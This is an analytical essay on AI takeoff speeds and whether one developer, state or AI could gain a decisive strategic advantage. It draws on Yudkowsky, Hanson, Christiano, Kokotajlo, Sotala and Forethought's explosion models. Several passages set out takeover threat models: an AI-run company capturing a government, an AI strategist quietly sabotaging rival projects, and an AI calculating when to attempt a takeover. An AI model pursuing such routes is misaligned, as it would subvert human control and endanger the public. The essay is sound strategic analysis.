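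Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the organisation now called MIRI, turned it into an argument about a single project. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), he asks how much further improvement an AI gets when it uses each improvement to make the next. He compares this to a nuclear reactor, in which *k* is the average number of new neutrons that each neutron leads to. The reaction dies out if *k* is below one and grows exponentially if *k* is above one. In the first reactor, in 1942, *k* was 1.0006 and the neutron level doubled every two minutes. It grew that slowly only because a few of the neutrons came out late. With the same *k* and no delay, the level would have doubled every tenth of a second.

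The delay therefore matters as well as the return. An AI that has to wait for new chip factories before it can improve resembles the slow reactor, while one that can rewrite its own software or acquire more computers resembles the fast one. Yudkowsky's evidence that AI will behave this way comes mainly from human evolution, not from the reactor. The step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as the step before it, so intelligence apparently didn't become drastically harder to improve as it increased, and humans could not redesign their own brains. This evidence is fairly weak, because the steps that are hard for engineers may differ from those that were hard for evolution.

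Yudkowsky expected a quick change, which he called *FOOM*. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* quotes him as meaning a jump within weeks or hours, confined to one place, that leaves an AI far smarter than anything else around. A seven-day lead over the nearest competitor could then grow into a wide technological gap, and the leading AI could shut its competitors down or limit their growth.

According to Grace's summary of *Superintelligence*, Bostrom looked at past technology races and found that the leader was usually a few months to a few years ahead of the next project. If a takeoff were much shorter than that, the leader would finish before any other project began its own, while a much longer takeoff would give others time to start. If the takeoff lasts about a year, the follower may start before the leader has finished. Bostrom thought the leader could still win in that case, because if progress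 keeps accelerating, a project that started just behind may be far behind by the time the leader reaches superintelligence.

He also thought that a follower who watched the leader closely would need months to switch to the leader's approach. Larks, a commenter on the summary, replied that anyone with access to the leader's code could run it. Another commenter answered that the follower might take a while to accept that its own approach had lost, and that the code might not suit its computers. Larks is right about a follower that can steal everything, but such a follower would probably be a government with excellent spies. A company that only hears rumours about the leader's methods would still have to rebuild them.

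### Hanson and Christiano

Robin Hanson began debating this with Yudkowsky in 2008. *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em* (Muehlhauser 2016) quotes the scenario he disputes, in which a small team with tiny resources finds one big innovation in AI design and quickly outgrows everyone else. Hanson doubts that such an innovation exists. In a conversation recorded by Open Philanthropy (2016), a grant-making organisation, he said that economies, ecosystems and large computer programs mostly improve through many small changes to many parts. He thinks the brain is probably similar. A new idea can transform a firm's position within its own industry, but rarely helps it much elsewhere. If AI works the same way, improvements will come from thousands of places, and a project that relies on its own will fall behind one that buys or copies other people's.

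Hanson also looks at earlier jumps in human power. Farming spread about equally through farmers taking over land and neighbours copying them. Northern Europe gained a great deal from being first to industrialise, but it needed trading partners, and others copied its machines. The first humans, by contrast, almost completely displaced their closest relatives, who could hardly trade with them or learn from them. The winner's share was larger when others found it harder to copy, which suggests that the key question about AI is how easily knowledge spreads between projects.

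Yudkowsky largely agrees that this is the question. He points out that China grew faster than Australia by importing knowledge that already existed, while chimpanzees couldn't import human genes and fell ever further behind. He lists conditions that would favour a single winner, and some of them can be compared with the industry of 2026:

| Condition for a single winner | In 2026 |
|---|---|
| Designs differ so much that projects can't use each other's work | Mostly false: the leading models share a basic design, and followers train on leaders' outputs |
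| Leaders keep most of their research secret | Increasingly true |
| There are few leading projects | True |
| The first AI to improve itself does so through an idea that nobody else has | Unknown, though rivals quickly matched OpenAI's first reasoning model |
| The AI can spread over far more hardware and still act as one | Unknown |

The first row is the clearest point in Hanson's favour. In 2013 Yudkowsky was impressed by how incompatible AI projects were, and he expected that to help the leader. He accepted that Hanson might be right that this would change, and said open-source chess programs had moved him towards thinking Hanson's scenario was "not completely unthinkable". But he believed that large enough returns would outweigh everything else on the list. Suppose, to take a deliberately absurd case, that one simple trick gave its finder superintelligence within five seconds. Nobody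 else would happen to find it in the same five seconds, and the finder would have no reason to sell it. The example shows why the two men could agree about how knowledge spreads and still expect different outcomes.

Paul Christiano argues in *Takeoff speeds* (2018) that a trick like that would have predecessors. A slightly worse version of something is easier to build than the thing itself, so he expects somebody to build slightly worse AI first. That AI would already transform the world, with growth almost as fast and military capabilities almost as great as the better AI would bring. By the time one project had the better version, its rivals would have something nearly as good. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* reports Christiano's proposed test, which is that world output should double over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within one year. He still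 gave a fast takeoff about a one in three chance.

So far, the evidence fits Christiano's view better than Yudkowsky's. The lead in AI capabilities has changed hands often since early 2024, and no company has made a jump that the others couldn't match. But humans did most of the research during that time. Grace notes that until an AI system drives most of its own improvement, which Bostrom called the crossover, the improvements come mainly from the rest of the world, so the rest of the world should be improving quickly too. The industry's history can't settle what happens after the crossover. Kokotajlo (2019) also argues in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* that a single project could win even if takeoff is gradual, and Christiano's argument doesn't rule this out.

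Christiano himself described how a sudden change in the value of resources could produce a single winner. AI research uses a small part of the world's resources. If it suddenly became the most important activity, a company with 0.01 percent of the world's resources at the old prices could hold 90 percent at the new ones. He thought this unlikely, because others would see the change coming and bid for the same resources. Companies now spend huge sums on chips, which suggests that many have seen it coming.

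### AI that improves its own software

The modern version of Good's argument doesn't depend on new chips. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) considers AI that can do all the work of AI researchers, from choosing a question to testing the finished system. A developer with such AI could run far more AI researchers than there are leading human ones. They would improve the software, which includes training methods, data, the tools around a model, and everything else that makes AI better apart from additional computing power. Better software would let the same chips run more or better AI researchers. If this loop keeps accelerating progress, the result is a software intelligence explosion.

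Diminishing returns weaken the loop because researchers find the easiest improvements first. The balance between the two depends on *r*, which is roughly the growth rate of software quality divided by the growth rate of the research effort behind it. If software becomes twice as efficient every six months, while the research effort needed to keep this up doubles every nine months, *r* is 1.5.

An explosion requires *r* to be greater than one. Each doubling of software quality roughly doubles the AI research labour that a fixed stock of chips can supply. To double quality again in the same time, the developer needs 2^(1/*r*) times as much labour. If *r* is 0.5, it needs four times as much but has only twice as much, so progress slows. If *r* is 1.2, it needs only about 1.8 times as much, and the surplus makes the next doubling faster.

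Forethought estimated that the efficiency of language models has doubled about every six months, a compromise between one analysis that found eight months for training and another that found about four for running them. The number of researchers, used as a rough measure of effort, probably grew more slowly. Forethought's follow-up, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), adjusted the estimate for limited compute and for AI getting smarter. It puts *r* between 0.4 and 3.6, with a median of 1.2 and about a 60 percent chance that progress accelerates at first.

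The next table uses the follow-up's formula, in which each doubling takes 2^(*p*(1/*r* − 1)) times as long as the one before. Here *p* measures how much extra labour helps when many researchers work in parallel and get in each other's way. The table uses *p* = 0.3 because that value turns a 900-fold increase in labour into a nearly eightfold speed-up, close to the paper's median.

| *r* | Labour needed to keep pace after a doubling | Length of the next doubling | Pace after ten doublings |
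|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 5.7 times | 37% longer | 4% of the starting pace |
| 1 | 2 times | the same | the same |
| 1.2 | 1.8 times | 3% shorter | 1.4 times |
| 3.6 | 1.2 times | 14% shorter | 4.5 times |

At the median value of *r*, ten doublings make software about a thousand times better but make progress only 1.4 times faster. Most of the speed would come from the initial jump, when AI replaces the human researchers, rather than from the feedback afterwards. The explosion that Good and Yudkowsky had in mind needs an *r* near the top of the range.

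For the initial jump, Forethought assumes that the developer replaces each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems that think 30 times as fast, which multiplies research labour by 900. Software progress would then be between 2 and 32 times as fast as in recent years, with a median of 8. Software has supplied about half of all AI progress, and the calculation assumes no additional chips, so the median estimate would make overall AI progress four times as fast.

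The loop can't continue for ever, because there must be a limit to what software can get out of a given chip. The follow-up estimates that this limit is between six and 16 factors of ten above the first fully automated research system. The lower end is based partly on how efficiently humans learn, and the upper end involves much guesswork. As software approaches the limit, *r* falls to zero.

After many simulated runs with values drawn from these ranges, the results were as follows:

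| Progress, at the recent overall pace | Chance of fitting it into a year | Chance of fitting it into four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years | about 60% | about 40% |
| At least 10 years | about 20% | about 10% |

Even the fastest takeoff in this table is slower than the one Yudkowsky described. Forethought thinks 30 years of progress in one year would require a major change in how AI works or enormous remaining room for improvement. It warns against trusting the exact numbers. The simulation assumes smooth trends, which either a new kind of AI or a dead end shortly after automation would break. It also assumes that nobody stops to check whether the new systems are safe.

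### Limited chips and long training runs

AI researchers need chips to test their ideas, and the software-only loop doesn't add any. The simulation calculates research input with a Cobb-Douglas function, *L*^α × *C*^(1−α), where *L* is labour, *C* is compute for experiments and α is the weight on labour. In this function, more labour can partly make up for scarce compute, however scarce compute becomes. With equal weights and the same compute, 900 times the labour gives 30 times the research input.

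Another formula gives a very different answer. Suppose labour and compute are harder to substitute for each other, so that research input equals 2/(1/*L* + 1/*C*), where both start at one. Then 900 times the labour with the same compute gives slightly less than twice the research input. So does a million times the labour, because nearly all the AI researchers would be waiting to use the chips. A software intelligence explosion would be impossible under this formula. Forethought acknowledges that the degree of substitution is an important assumption. Historical data can't show which formula holds with hundreds of times more labour, since no company has ever had that much labour relative to its chips.

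*AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of rapid AI progress, draws on interviews with AI researchers, who expected to make progress 40 percent more slowly with a tenth of their compute. If that is right, compute is less of a constraint than either formula above implies. With some further assumptions, *AI 2027* concludes that automation on this scale would make software progress 21 times as fast. In a separate survey of only five researchers, estimates of the speed-up in overall AI progress ranged from twofold to 20-fold, with a geometric mean of five. When the same researchers estimated each source of the speed-up separately, the mean rose to 14.

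These answers are a weak basis for a forecast. Researchers can probably judge what they would do with a tenth of their chips, because many have worked at places with fewer. But the automated laboratory would have only one nine-hundredth of today's compute for each unit of research labour. With so little compute, the AI researchers might run out of useful experiments small enough to run. On the other hand, they might be much better than humans at choosing experiments, catching bugs before a run starts and learning from small tests. The survey respondents expected these gains, but nobody has measured them at this scale.

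Training time is a separate obstacle. If each new generation takes three months to train, four generations take a year, however clever the researchers are. Forethought replies that better algorithms also reduce the compute needed for training, so a developer can use some of its progress to shorten training runs. After an eightfold gain in efficiency, it could train an equally good model in about 11 days instead of three months. Any gain used to shorten training can't also be used to improve the model, so each generation would come sooner but be a smaller improvement. A version of the simulation that includes this trade-off still allows a year of progress several times faster than today's.

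According to Forethought, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett doubt that a software explosion would continue beyond a tenfold improvement in algorithms. Effective compute, which combines chips and software, has recently grown about tenfold a year, so on their view the explosion would add roughly one year of progress and then stall. A leader might gain a year on a follower that hadn't started, but not a decade. Further progress would depend on chips, and the developers with access to the most chips would have the advantage whether or not they had automated their research first.

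How close developers are to full automation is also uncertain. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has set a target of fully automated AI research by 2028. Forethought reported in March 2025 that the best AI systems could already outperform human experts on some AI research tasks when both had two hours, but that the humans did better with more time. AI has advanced a lot since then, so this is a minimum for what systems can do in late 2026. But good results on tasks someone else defined don't show that an AI can choose which questions are worth the computing power. An AI that wrote all the code but left that choice to humans would speed up research without starting the loop, because the humans would become the bottleneck.

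### What a faster pace does to a lead

Suppose a follower is four months behind when the leader automates its research. At three times the old pace, the leader makes 12 months' worth of progress in those four months, and at ten times the old pace it makes 40 months' worth. The gap in capability therefore grows. But if the follower automates its research four months later and speeds up in the same way, it still reaches each level of capability four months after the leader.

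In the next example, both developers work at three times the old pace for the first four months after automation, and at ten times the old pace for the next four. Then they reach the limits of what software can do.

| Months since the leader automated | Leader's progress, in old-pace months | Follower's progress | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −4 | 4 |
| 4 | 12 | 0 | 12 |
| 8 | 52 | 12 | 40 |
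| 12 | 52 | 52 | 0 |

The gap between the leader and the follower grows tenfold and then disappears. At its widest, it is slightly more than the three years of progress between GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, and OpenAI's o3. A military planner or hacker with o3 would have a large advantage over one with GPT-3.5, and in this scenario even the follower starts with AI that can replace top researchers. But the leader has only a few months to use its advantage before the follower catches up. If it can't stop the follower in that time, by persuasion, sabotage or force, the outcome may be two equally powerful developers. The leader would also have to turn its software lead into something physical, such as weapons or defences, and factories take time to build.

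How many developers could compete depends on how far apart they are when automation begins. If automation made progress ten times faster, the lags on Epoch AI's index in July 2026 would put Anthropic less than ten months behind OpenAI and Google about 50 months behind, measured in progress at the old pace. A takeoff from those positions would be more likely to leave two contenders than one, at least at first. Google could well be too late, and the open-weight developers almost certainly would be. But we can't tell from public rankings which company is closest to automating its research, and one company might do so half a year before the others even if its released models were no better than theirs.

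The single-winner argument requires very fast progress. The simulation above gave about a 40 percent chance that three years of progress fits into four months. In that case, a follower four months behind would at some point be at least three years of progress behind. In the other 60 percent, the gap would be smaller, and the follower might have a good chance of resisting. These chances assume that someone fully automates AI research, so the overall chance that a four-month lead grows to three years is lower.

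### What could lengthen the lead

The follower may not accelerate in the same way. Much of its progress before the takeoff may have come from the leader's papers, former staff and model outputs. If the leader cuts these off, the follower has to make the remaining progress alone. A follower that was four months from full automation and got half its progress from the leader would then need eight months, so the lead in clock time would double before the follower's takeoff began.

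Self-improvement could also help a follower if the leader keeps selling its best models. If the leader uses each model to build the next and releases the third, a follower could use that model to build a fourth without having paid for the research behind the first two. Each release would give the follower better AI researchers. The leader could avoid this by keeping its best models for itself and selling weaker or more specialised ones. It could also limit how much each customer uses them, since running thousands of AI researchers takes a great deal of model output. Either measure would reduce its revenue when it needs money for chips. A developer that expected to win everything within a year might accept the loss, but one that expected a ten-year race would find it harder.

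Unequal compute lengthens the lead even if nobody hoards anything. If the researchers interviewed for *AI 2027* are right that a tenth of the chips means 40 percent slower progress, a follower with a tenth of the leader's chips would need 20 months to do what the leader did in 12. This assumes both have equally many researchers. Once the researchers are programs that run on the same chips, the follower would have about a tenth as many, and the delay would be longer. This is a serious problem for the Chinese developers and most start-ups, but it matters less among OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, whose AI laboratories have fairly similar amounts of compute.

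Automated research would probably also leak less. AI systems doing research don't take jobs with competitors, talk to friends or warn journalists, and a company with a few dozen people involved in the work has far fewer possible sources of leaks than one with thousands. A follower would also learn much less by hiring a competitor's staff if those staff no longer understood how the newest models worked. Leaders could still choose to publish, and a government might require them to share information. But less knowledge would spread through people changing jobs, which has kept developers close together.

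Theft might become more valuable as leaks become rarer. A thief who stole an automated researcher's weights and had enough chips to run them could immediately have the equivalent of an entire research department. Larks made a similar point in the discussion of Bostrom's book, arguing that a country that leaves a joint nuclear programme has to build its own reactors, while one that leaves a joint AI project may need only a few stolen thumb drives. One successful theft could erase the leader's software advantage, so the single-winner argument works only if the leader can protect its models from the world's best-equipped spies throughout the takeoff.

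Safety checks would shorten the lead. Yudkowsky thought that a careful project would let its AI modify itself only after showing that the changes preserved the AI's goals, and that this might be a significant handicap against less careful rivals. In the example above, a leader that paused for four months before its first automated generation would lose its whole lead to a follower that didn't pause. With a one-year lead, it would still be eight months ahead after the same pause.

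Finally, the leader would have to be willing to use its advantage. Bostrom argued that a superintelligence with a decisive strategic advantage would be more likely than a group of humans to use it to become the world's only power. Larks suggested that the United States would probably have refused a gamble with even odds of world dominance or destruction, but an AI with no aversion to risk might accept it. Christiano doubted that a company would get the chance, because he thought others would be more likely to seize an economically dominant firm's assets by force than to let it take theirs. A company that had opened a gap of several years would still have its offices and data centres in a country with an army, and would have only a few months to protect itself from that army before its rivals caught up.

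## Does a technological lead survive a slow takeoff?

If takeoff lasts for years, a leader that is a few months ahead won't finish before its rivals start. It could still win if it kept its lead and each month of that lead gave it a much larger advantage than it does now. Whether it can keep the lead depends mostly on how much of its progress it makes alone. If a company gets most of its new ideas from the same papers and open models as everyone else, its lead in months will shrink as the whole field speeds up.

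### The comparison with the Industrial Revolution

In his 2019 essay, Kokotajlo was answering people who thought that no single project could dominate in a slow takeoff, because it would have to innovate faster than the rest of the world combined. He accepted Christiano's picture of a future like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times as fast. Even so, he gave a chance of at least 30 percent that one project, or one AI, would be able to gain a decisive strategic advantage. His argument has four premises:

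1. In the industrial era, a country 30 years ahead of all others in technology could have conquered the world.
2. When technology advances 10 to 100 times faster, a lead of 3 to 0.3 years is worth as much as 30 years was then.
3. Leads of 0.3 to 3 years are common among technology projects.
4. A leading AI project has a reasonable chance of keeping such a lead for the few years that the takeoff lasts.

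His evidence for the power of a 30-year lead comes from military history. Iron-hulled steamships made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860, and a fighter plane could keep shooting down planes 30 years older until it ran out of ammunition. He also uses the Elo rating from chess, where a player rated 400 points higher wins about 90 percent of the time. He guesses that Germany in 1939 would have had a 400-point advantage over the entire world of 1910. He thinks no country conquered the world in that period because several great powers advanced together and kept one another in check.

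Kokotajlo says he is no historian. An army from 1939 would have needed more fuel and steel than the economy of 1910 could supply. Winning battles is also easier than ruling conquered territory. In 2001 the United States invaded Afghanistan, where its opponents fought largely with weapons left over from the 1980s, and 20 years later the Taliban were back in power. The 30-year figure also comes from great powers, which already had a sizeable share of the world's resources. A small company would need a longer lead than a large country, because a country with an eighth of the world's output has to double in size three times to match the present world economy, while a company with a 100,000th has to double almost 17 times.

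Leads that were long enough were also less common in 2026 than Kokotajlo supposed. On Epoch AI's index in July, Anthropic was less than a month behind OpenAI, and Google was five months behind. OpenAI's lead over Google would have been long enough only if progress were close to 100 times as fast as in the Industrial Revolution. Its lead over Anthropic would have been too short at any pace in Kokotajlo's range.

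Kokotajlo argues that a project could keep its lead because leaks and spying would speed up much less than research, since people and institutions would still work at human speed. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project but still needed four more years to build a bomb. Britain failed to keep its early industrial technology at home despite banning its export, but a company has far fewer people to watch than a whole economy. He also thought a leader could live on investors' money for about five years without selling its best technology, pointing to DeepMind, which was then losing about a billion dollars a year. Data centres have made the race far more expensive since then, so a company that gave up its sales would need extremely patient investors or a government behind it.

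Kokotajlo imagines the leading companies becoming secretive early in the takeoff. The leader starts a year ahead, but leaks and sales cut its lead to six months. He equates those six months with 15 to 150 years of progress in the industrial era. If progress were 10 to 100 times as fast as in that era, six months would equal only 5 to 50 years, and the lead would meet his 30-year standard only if progress were at least 60 times as fast.

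### Leads in ideas and leads in clock time

Kokotajlo later found a more serious mistake, which he says none of his critics had noticed. He explained it in his *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (2021) and advised against including the original essay in a collection of the best posts of 2019. He had confused a lead in ideas (the number of ideas the leader has and the follower lacks) with a lead in clock time (how long the follower needs to reach the leader's present total).

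Some invented figures show the difference. Suppose a project gains 30 new ideas a year at the old pace.

| | Old pace | 10 times faster | 100 times faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| New ideas a year | 30 | 300 | 3,000 |
| Time a follower needs to gain 90 ideas | 3 years | 0.3 years | 11 days |
| Time a follower needs to gain 900 ideas | 30 years | 3 years | 0.3 years |

A company that is three years ahead when the acceleration begins, at a pace of 30 ideas a year, has 90 ideas that its rival lacks. Once everyone gains 300 ideas a year, the rival can make up those 90 in less than four months. Dominance still takes a lead of 900 ideas, which was 30 years of progress at the old pace. To stay three years ahead, the company has to increase its stock of secret ideas tenfold, from 90 to 900. Kokotajlo compares this to turning a 3-year lead into a 30-year lead during the 20th century.

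Whether the company can do this depends on what the projects share. In Kokotajlo's model, a project with access to more ideas finds new ones faster, and it can release or hoard each discovery. If every project hoards all its discoveries, the gap in ideas grows while the lead in clock time stays the same, as in a fast takeoff. Kokotajlo compares such projects to identical cars that accelerate onto a motorway three seconds apart. Suppose the leader speeds up to 300 ideas a year and its rival does so three years later. In those three years the leader gains 900 ideas and the rival gains 90, so the gap grows from 90 ideas to 900, which is enough for dominance.

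The result is very different if 90 percent of the leader's new ideas are public discoveries, which Kokotajlo compares to a strong wind that pushes both cars equally. The leader gains 300 ideas a year, and its rival gets 270 of them. Even if the rival discovers nothing on its own, the gap grows by only 30 ideas a year. After three years the lead has doubled to 180 ideas, but measured in time it has shrunk from three years to eight months, because the rival now gains 270 ideas a year.

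The next table extends this example. It shows how long a leader that starts 90 ideas ahead needs to get 900 ahead, if its rival has access to all the ideas the leader doesn't keep secret and finds no others.

| Share of new ideas that only the leader has | At 10 times the old pace | At 100 times the old pace |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 27 years | 2.7 years |
| 30% | 9 years | 11 months |
| 90% | 3 years | under 4 months |

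On these figures, Kokotajlo's correction weakens his argument most at the slower end of his range. At 100 times the old pace, a leader that keeps only a tenth of new ideas to itself could get 900 ideas ahead within three years. But by then its rival would have gained about 7,300 new ideas, and a lead of 900 might no longer be enough for dominance. The model keeps the lead needed for dominance fixed, and nobody knows whether it would stay fixed. When a commenter asked about this, Kokotajlo called the model "a bit janky" and said there was probably a better one that tied dominance directly to the lead in ideas.

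Another commenter pointed out that secrets may become more valuable if research speeds up and leaks don't. DeepSeek took about four months to match OpenAI's first reasoning model. If every secret lasts four months, a leader that discovers 30 ideas a year on its own has ten secrets at any time, while one that discovers 3,000 has 1,000, which is enough for dominance in this example. Kokotajlo agreed that this makes a DSA more likely than in earlier periods of rapid growth, but wasn't sure it outweighs the automatic shrinking of leads.

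He still thinks a slow takeoff can produce a DSA, but he has given up his main reason for expecting one. He says the corrected argument supports nearly the opposite conclusion if many projects contribute to progress. The AI industry of 2026 is between his two cases, but it looks closer to the one in which most ideas are public, because followers still learn so much from the leaders. That could change if AI systems took over the research.

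### One company with much of the research

Kokotajlo still sees one way for a company to win through technology alone. He thinks that doing about 30 percent of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably be enough for a DSA. In the table above, a leader with 30 percent needs nine years at ten times the old pace, so his claim fits the faster takeoffs much better.

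The advantage of a 30 percent share of research also depends on the runner-up's share. At the end of 2025, OpenAI used about 28 percent of the compute of the five leading American developers, and Google DeepMind used about 26 percent. If compute is a fair guide to research, both were close to Kokotajlo's figure, but they can't both dominate. If the two companies kept their discoveries secret, OpenAI's lead in ideas would grow each year by only the difference between their shares, about 2 percent of all new ideas. Kokotajlo's 30 percent claim is plausible only if the rest of the research is divided among much smaller projects.

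### States, and small groups that capture them

Christiano conceded more than Kokotajlo had expected. He agreed that a major world power could pull ahead in technology and eventually win a war easily, and that this would take less and less time as progress accelerated. He doubted only that a company could do it. A state starts with a larger share of the world's resources, and it can pay for secret research out of taxes, so it doesn't have to sell its discoveries to keep competing.

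Kokotajlo replied that a company wouldn't need to fight the United States if it could gain control of the American government through lobbying, activism and perhaps some dirty tricks, with AI's help. He usually imagines that AI systems have already taken over the company. His historical evidence is in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* (2020), an essay he wrote for AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI.

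Kokotajlo concludes from three historical cases that a small group with somewhat better technology and diplomacy can occasionally defeat a much larger one. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men and set out to conquer an empire of several million people. He took the Aztec emperor hostage, ruled the capital through him for a time, and recruited local peoples who resented Aztec rule. Francisco Pizarro used a similar method in Peru with 168 soldiers. The Portuguese commander Afonso de Albuquerque seized strategic ports around the Indian Ocean, usually with about a thousand European soldiers, from states that sometimes had more cannons than him.

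Critics of the essay objected that disease was responsible for much of the success of the Spanish conquests. Smallpox swept through Mexico during the war, and Peru had just been through both an epidemic and a civil war. Kokotajlo at first accepted that such conquests might require a period of chaos, but he withdrew that concession after reading three long histories. Albuquerque's campaign supports his later view because neither plague nor civil war contributed to it. However, Albuquerque wanted ports and didn't try to conquer whole empires.

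These cases show that such takeovers are possible, but not how likely they are, because Kokotajlo chose cases that succeeded. He says that the conquistadors had few failures, but he doesn't count them. In the final attack on the Aztec capital, Cortés had about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 local allies, so about 99 percent of his army came from Mexico. An AI company would need a comparable number of supporters, and it would face officials who have lived alongside it for years and can learn from what Cortés did. But officials who rely on the company's AI for advice might have trouble noticing what the company was doing.

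A successful capture would change which developers matter as well as how many. A company with mediocre models and excellent political connections might win, and the technological leader might end up working for it.

### An advantage in one field

In the example above, dominance requires a lead of 900 ideas in technology as a whole. A much smaller lead might be enough if it were in the right field. Sotala argued in *Decisive Strategic Advantage without a Hard Takeoff (part 1)* (2016) that a fast takeoff could give an AI a DSA but isn't the only way to get one. An AI needs some means of attack that overcomes humanity's defences, and it could be unremarkable in most other fields. Attackers often have the easier job, because defenders have to stop every attack. Attackers can also adopt new technology without waiting for laws or committees.

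An AI that wrecked the human economy would lose its electricity unless it could run power stations itself, so to take over it would need the ability to rebuild as well as to destroy. Sotala adds that how capable the AI has to be depends on its goals. An AI that aimed to protect the people now alive couldn't use its most destructive methods, and would need greater skill to take over by gentler ones.

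Sotala's *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"* (2018) introduced the term "major strategic advantage" for a lead too small for world domination but large enough to cause a global catastrophe, with ten million deaths or more. Several AI systems could have such an advantage at once, and each might have a reason to act early. Suppose an AI has a 20 percent chance of taking over now and would have a 60 percent chance next year, but there is an 80 percent chance that a rival moves first if the AI waits. If moving second means certain failure, waiting gives it a 12 percent chance of success, so it does better to act now. A world with many AI systems could therefore suffer several failed takeovers before any system was strong enough to succeed.

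Sotala also describes a slow route that involves no attack. Companies and governments hand over one decision after another to AI systems because it is profitable, until they depend on the systems too heavily to stop. In another scenario, a large company follows the advice of a single AI strategist, which quietly sabotages other AI projects until the company dominates the world. The managers would formally be in charge, but the AI would be the only relevant actor.

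Sotala argues persuasively that doing enormous damage doesn't require general superiority. His case for a lasting DSA is weaker, because controlling the world takes many abilities. As Kokotajlo pointed out in the discussion of his review, progress in each ability may come in jumps that favour different projects, but if taking over requires many abilities, the jumps might average out and leave the projects about equally strong. Kimi K3 illustrates this unevenness. It beat the best American models at one kind of coding but was far behind them at hacking. If attack is much easier than defence, a follower could also use the same kind of attack against the leader, and the advantage might go to whichever struck first.

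### Coalitions against the leader

The calculations so far assume that the leader's rivals act separately, but the rivals could share their discoveries with one another and withhold them from the leader. Suppose the world produces 300 ideas a year, and the leader discovers 30 of them and starts 90 ahead. Its rivals together gain 270 ideas a year, so they close the gap in four and a half months. If the leader does 30 percent of the research instead, they take nine months. Only a leader that does more than half of all research can stay ahead of everyone else combined. Kokotajlo set out to refute this condition, and he was right that a leader doesn't have to meet it when its rivals are divided.

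Kokotajlo doubted that the projects trailing the leader would unite against it. He thought AI progress came mostly from a few exceptional people talking face to face, which makes it harder to pool than trade is. A large coalition would also have more members who might leak its secrets to the leader. The second to tenth most powerful countries could usually defeat the most powerful one together, but they rarely ally to do so. He expected some projects to join forces, but into two or three blocs of nearly equal strength rather than many. If a coalition did unite nearly everyone, it would itself be a single project that could gain a decisive strategic advantage (DSA).

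His point about exceptional people is much less convincing now that developers depend heavily on chips, which companies can pool by contract. Anthropic already rents a whole data centre from xAI. Any two of Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta together used more compute at the end of 2025 than OpenAI did, so a coalition strong enough to match the leader might need only two members. But they might not trust each other with their best research, especially if each hoped to lead the coalition. They might also notice the danger too late if the leader kept its best models private.

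### How many actors would remain

The versions of the argument differ a good deal in how many relevant actors they leave at the end of a slow takeoff.

| Version | What it requires | Relevant actors left |
|---|---|---|
| Every project hoards its ideas | A leader well ahead at the start | One, or two if the runner-up is only weeks behind |
| Most ideas are public | Continued publishing, hiring and copying | Most of those near the front at the start |
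| One company does 30% of the research | Much smaller rivals and very fast progress | One |
| A major state pulls ahead | A rival state that can't keep up | One |
| A small group captures a state | Weak resistance from inside the government | One, perhaps not a leading developer |
| An AI has an edge in one kind of attack | Weak defences and the ability to rebuild | One if it succeeds, otherwise several able to cause a catastrophe |
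| Rivals combine | Trust among the members | Two or three blocs |

If technology alone decided the matter, a slow takeoff starting with the leaders of 2026 would probably leave several relevant actors. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are too close together, and learn too much from the same sources, for any of them to build the lead that Kokotajlo's argument requires. A single winner would more likely be a state, or a group that had captured one. Economic growth could also widen a small lead if the leader reinvested its profits. RAND's *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026) examines when early leads in AGI last or fade.

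If the developers formed two or three blocs, the number of people with influence might fall much less than the number of competing groups. A bloc of three companies would still have three chief executives and three boards, and any of them could threaten to join another bloc.

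## Can an economic lead become permanent?

If AI made one country's economy grow much faster than all others, that country could eventually produce nearly all of the world's output. Its rivals would still exist but would be too poor to compete with it in chips, factories or weapons. The researcher Tom Davidson examines this route to dominance in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025). His conclusions are tentative, and he leaves out war to see how far economic growth alone could take a leader.

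### Why accelerating growth widens a gap

Two countries that grow at the same constant rate keep the same relative size. If the American economy is eight times as large as the British one and both grow by 3 percent a year, it will still be eight times as large in a century.

Davidson expects growth to accelerate after AGI. A rich country today can buy more machines, but it can't buy a larger workforce in the same way. With AGI and capable robots, it could spend its output on more labour, which would produce more output to spend on labour. He illustrates this with the equation *Y*(*t*) = *Y*₀ / (1 − *kY*₀*t*), where *Y*₀ is a country's starting output and *k* is a constant. A country's growth rate is then *k* times its current output, so a country with twice the output grows twice as fast.

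The same effect appears if we measure the lead in years. A country with 50 percent more output than its rival is about 14 years ahead at 3 percent growth. If both follow the same accelerating path, the rival stays 14 years behind, but economies grow more in each 14-year period, so the leader's percentage lead widens.

| Time for output to double | Leader's output, as a multiple of the rival's | Leader's share of their joint output |
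|---|---|---|
| 23 years (3% growth) | 1.5 | 60% |
| 14 years | 2 | 67% |
| 7 years | 4 | 80% |
| 2 years | 128 | 99% |

Davidson thinks that with the best possible technology, both AI labour and physical infrastructure could double in weeks. He acknowledges that most economists don't expect AGI to speed up growth much. In AI Frontiers' *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, the physicist Damon Binder argues that growth will accelerate greatly, partly because AI labour gets cheaper so quickly. Even if the first AGI cost as much as a human worker, he expects it to cost a fraction as much within a year. But cheaper AI labour doesn't guarantee cheaper mines and factories. Someone who reposted *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (Moorhouse 2026), an interview with Binder, commented that his work shows an industrial explosion is possible but gives very little indication of how likely it is.

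### More than half of the world economy

The simple version of Davidson's argument assumes that countries neither trade nor copy one another. If they trade, the trading bloc, rather than each country, grows faster as it gets larger. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, so if it stopped trading with other countries, they could trade among themselves and outgrow it. It also couldn't easily negotiate a larger share, because without a deal its share would shrink towards zero. Davidson concludes that a country needs more than half of world output before it can outgrow everyone else.

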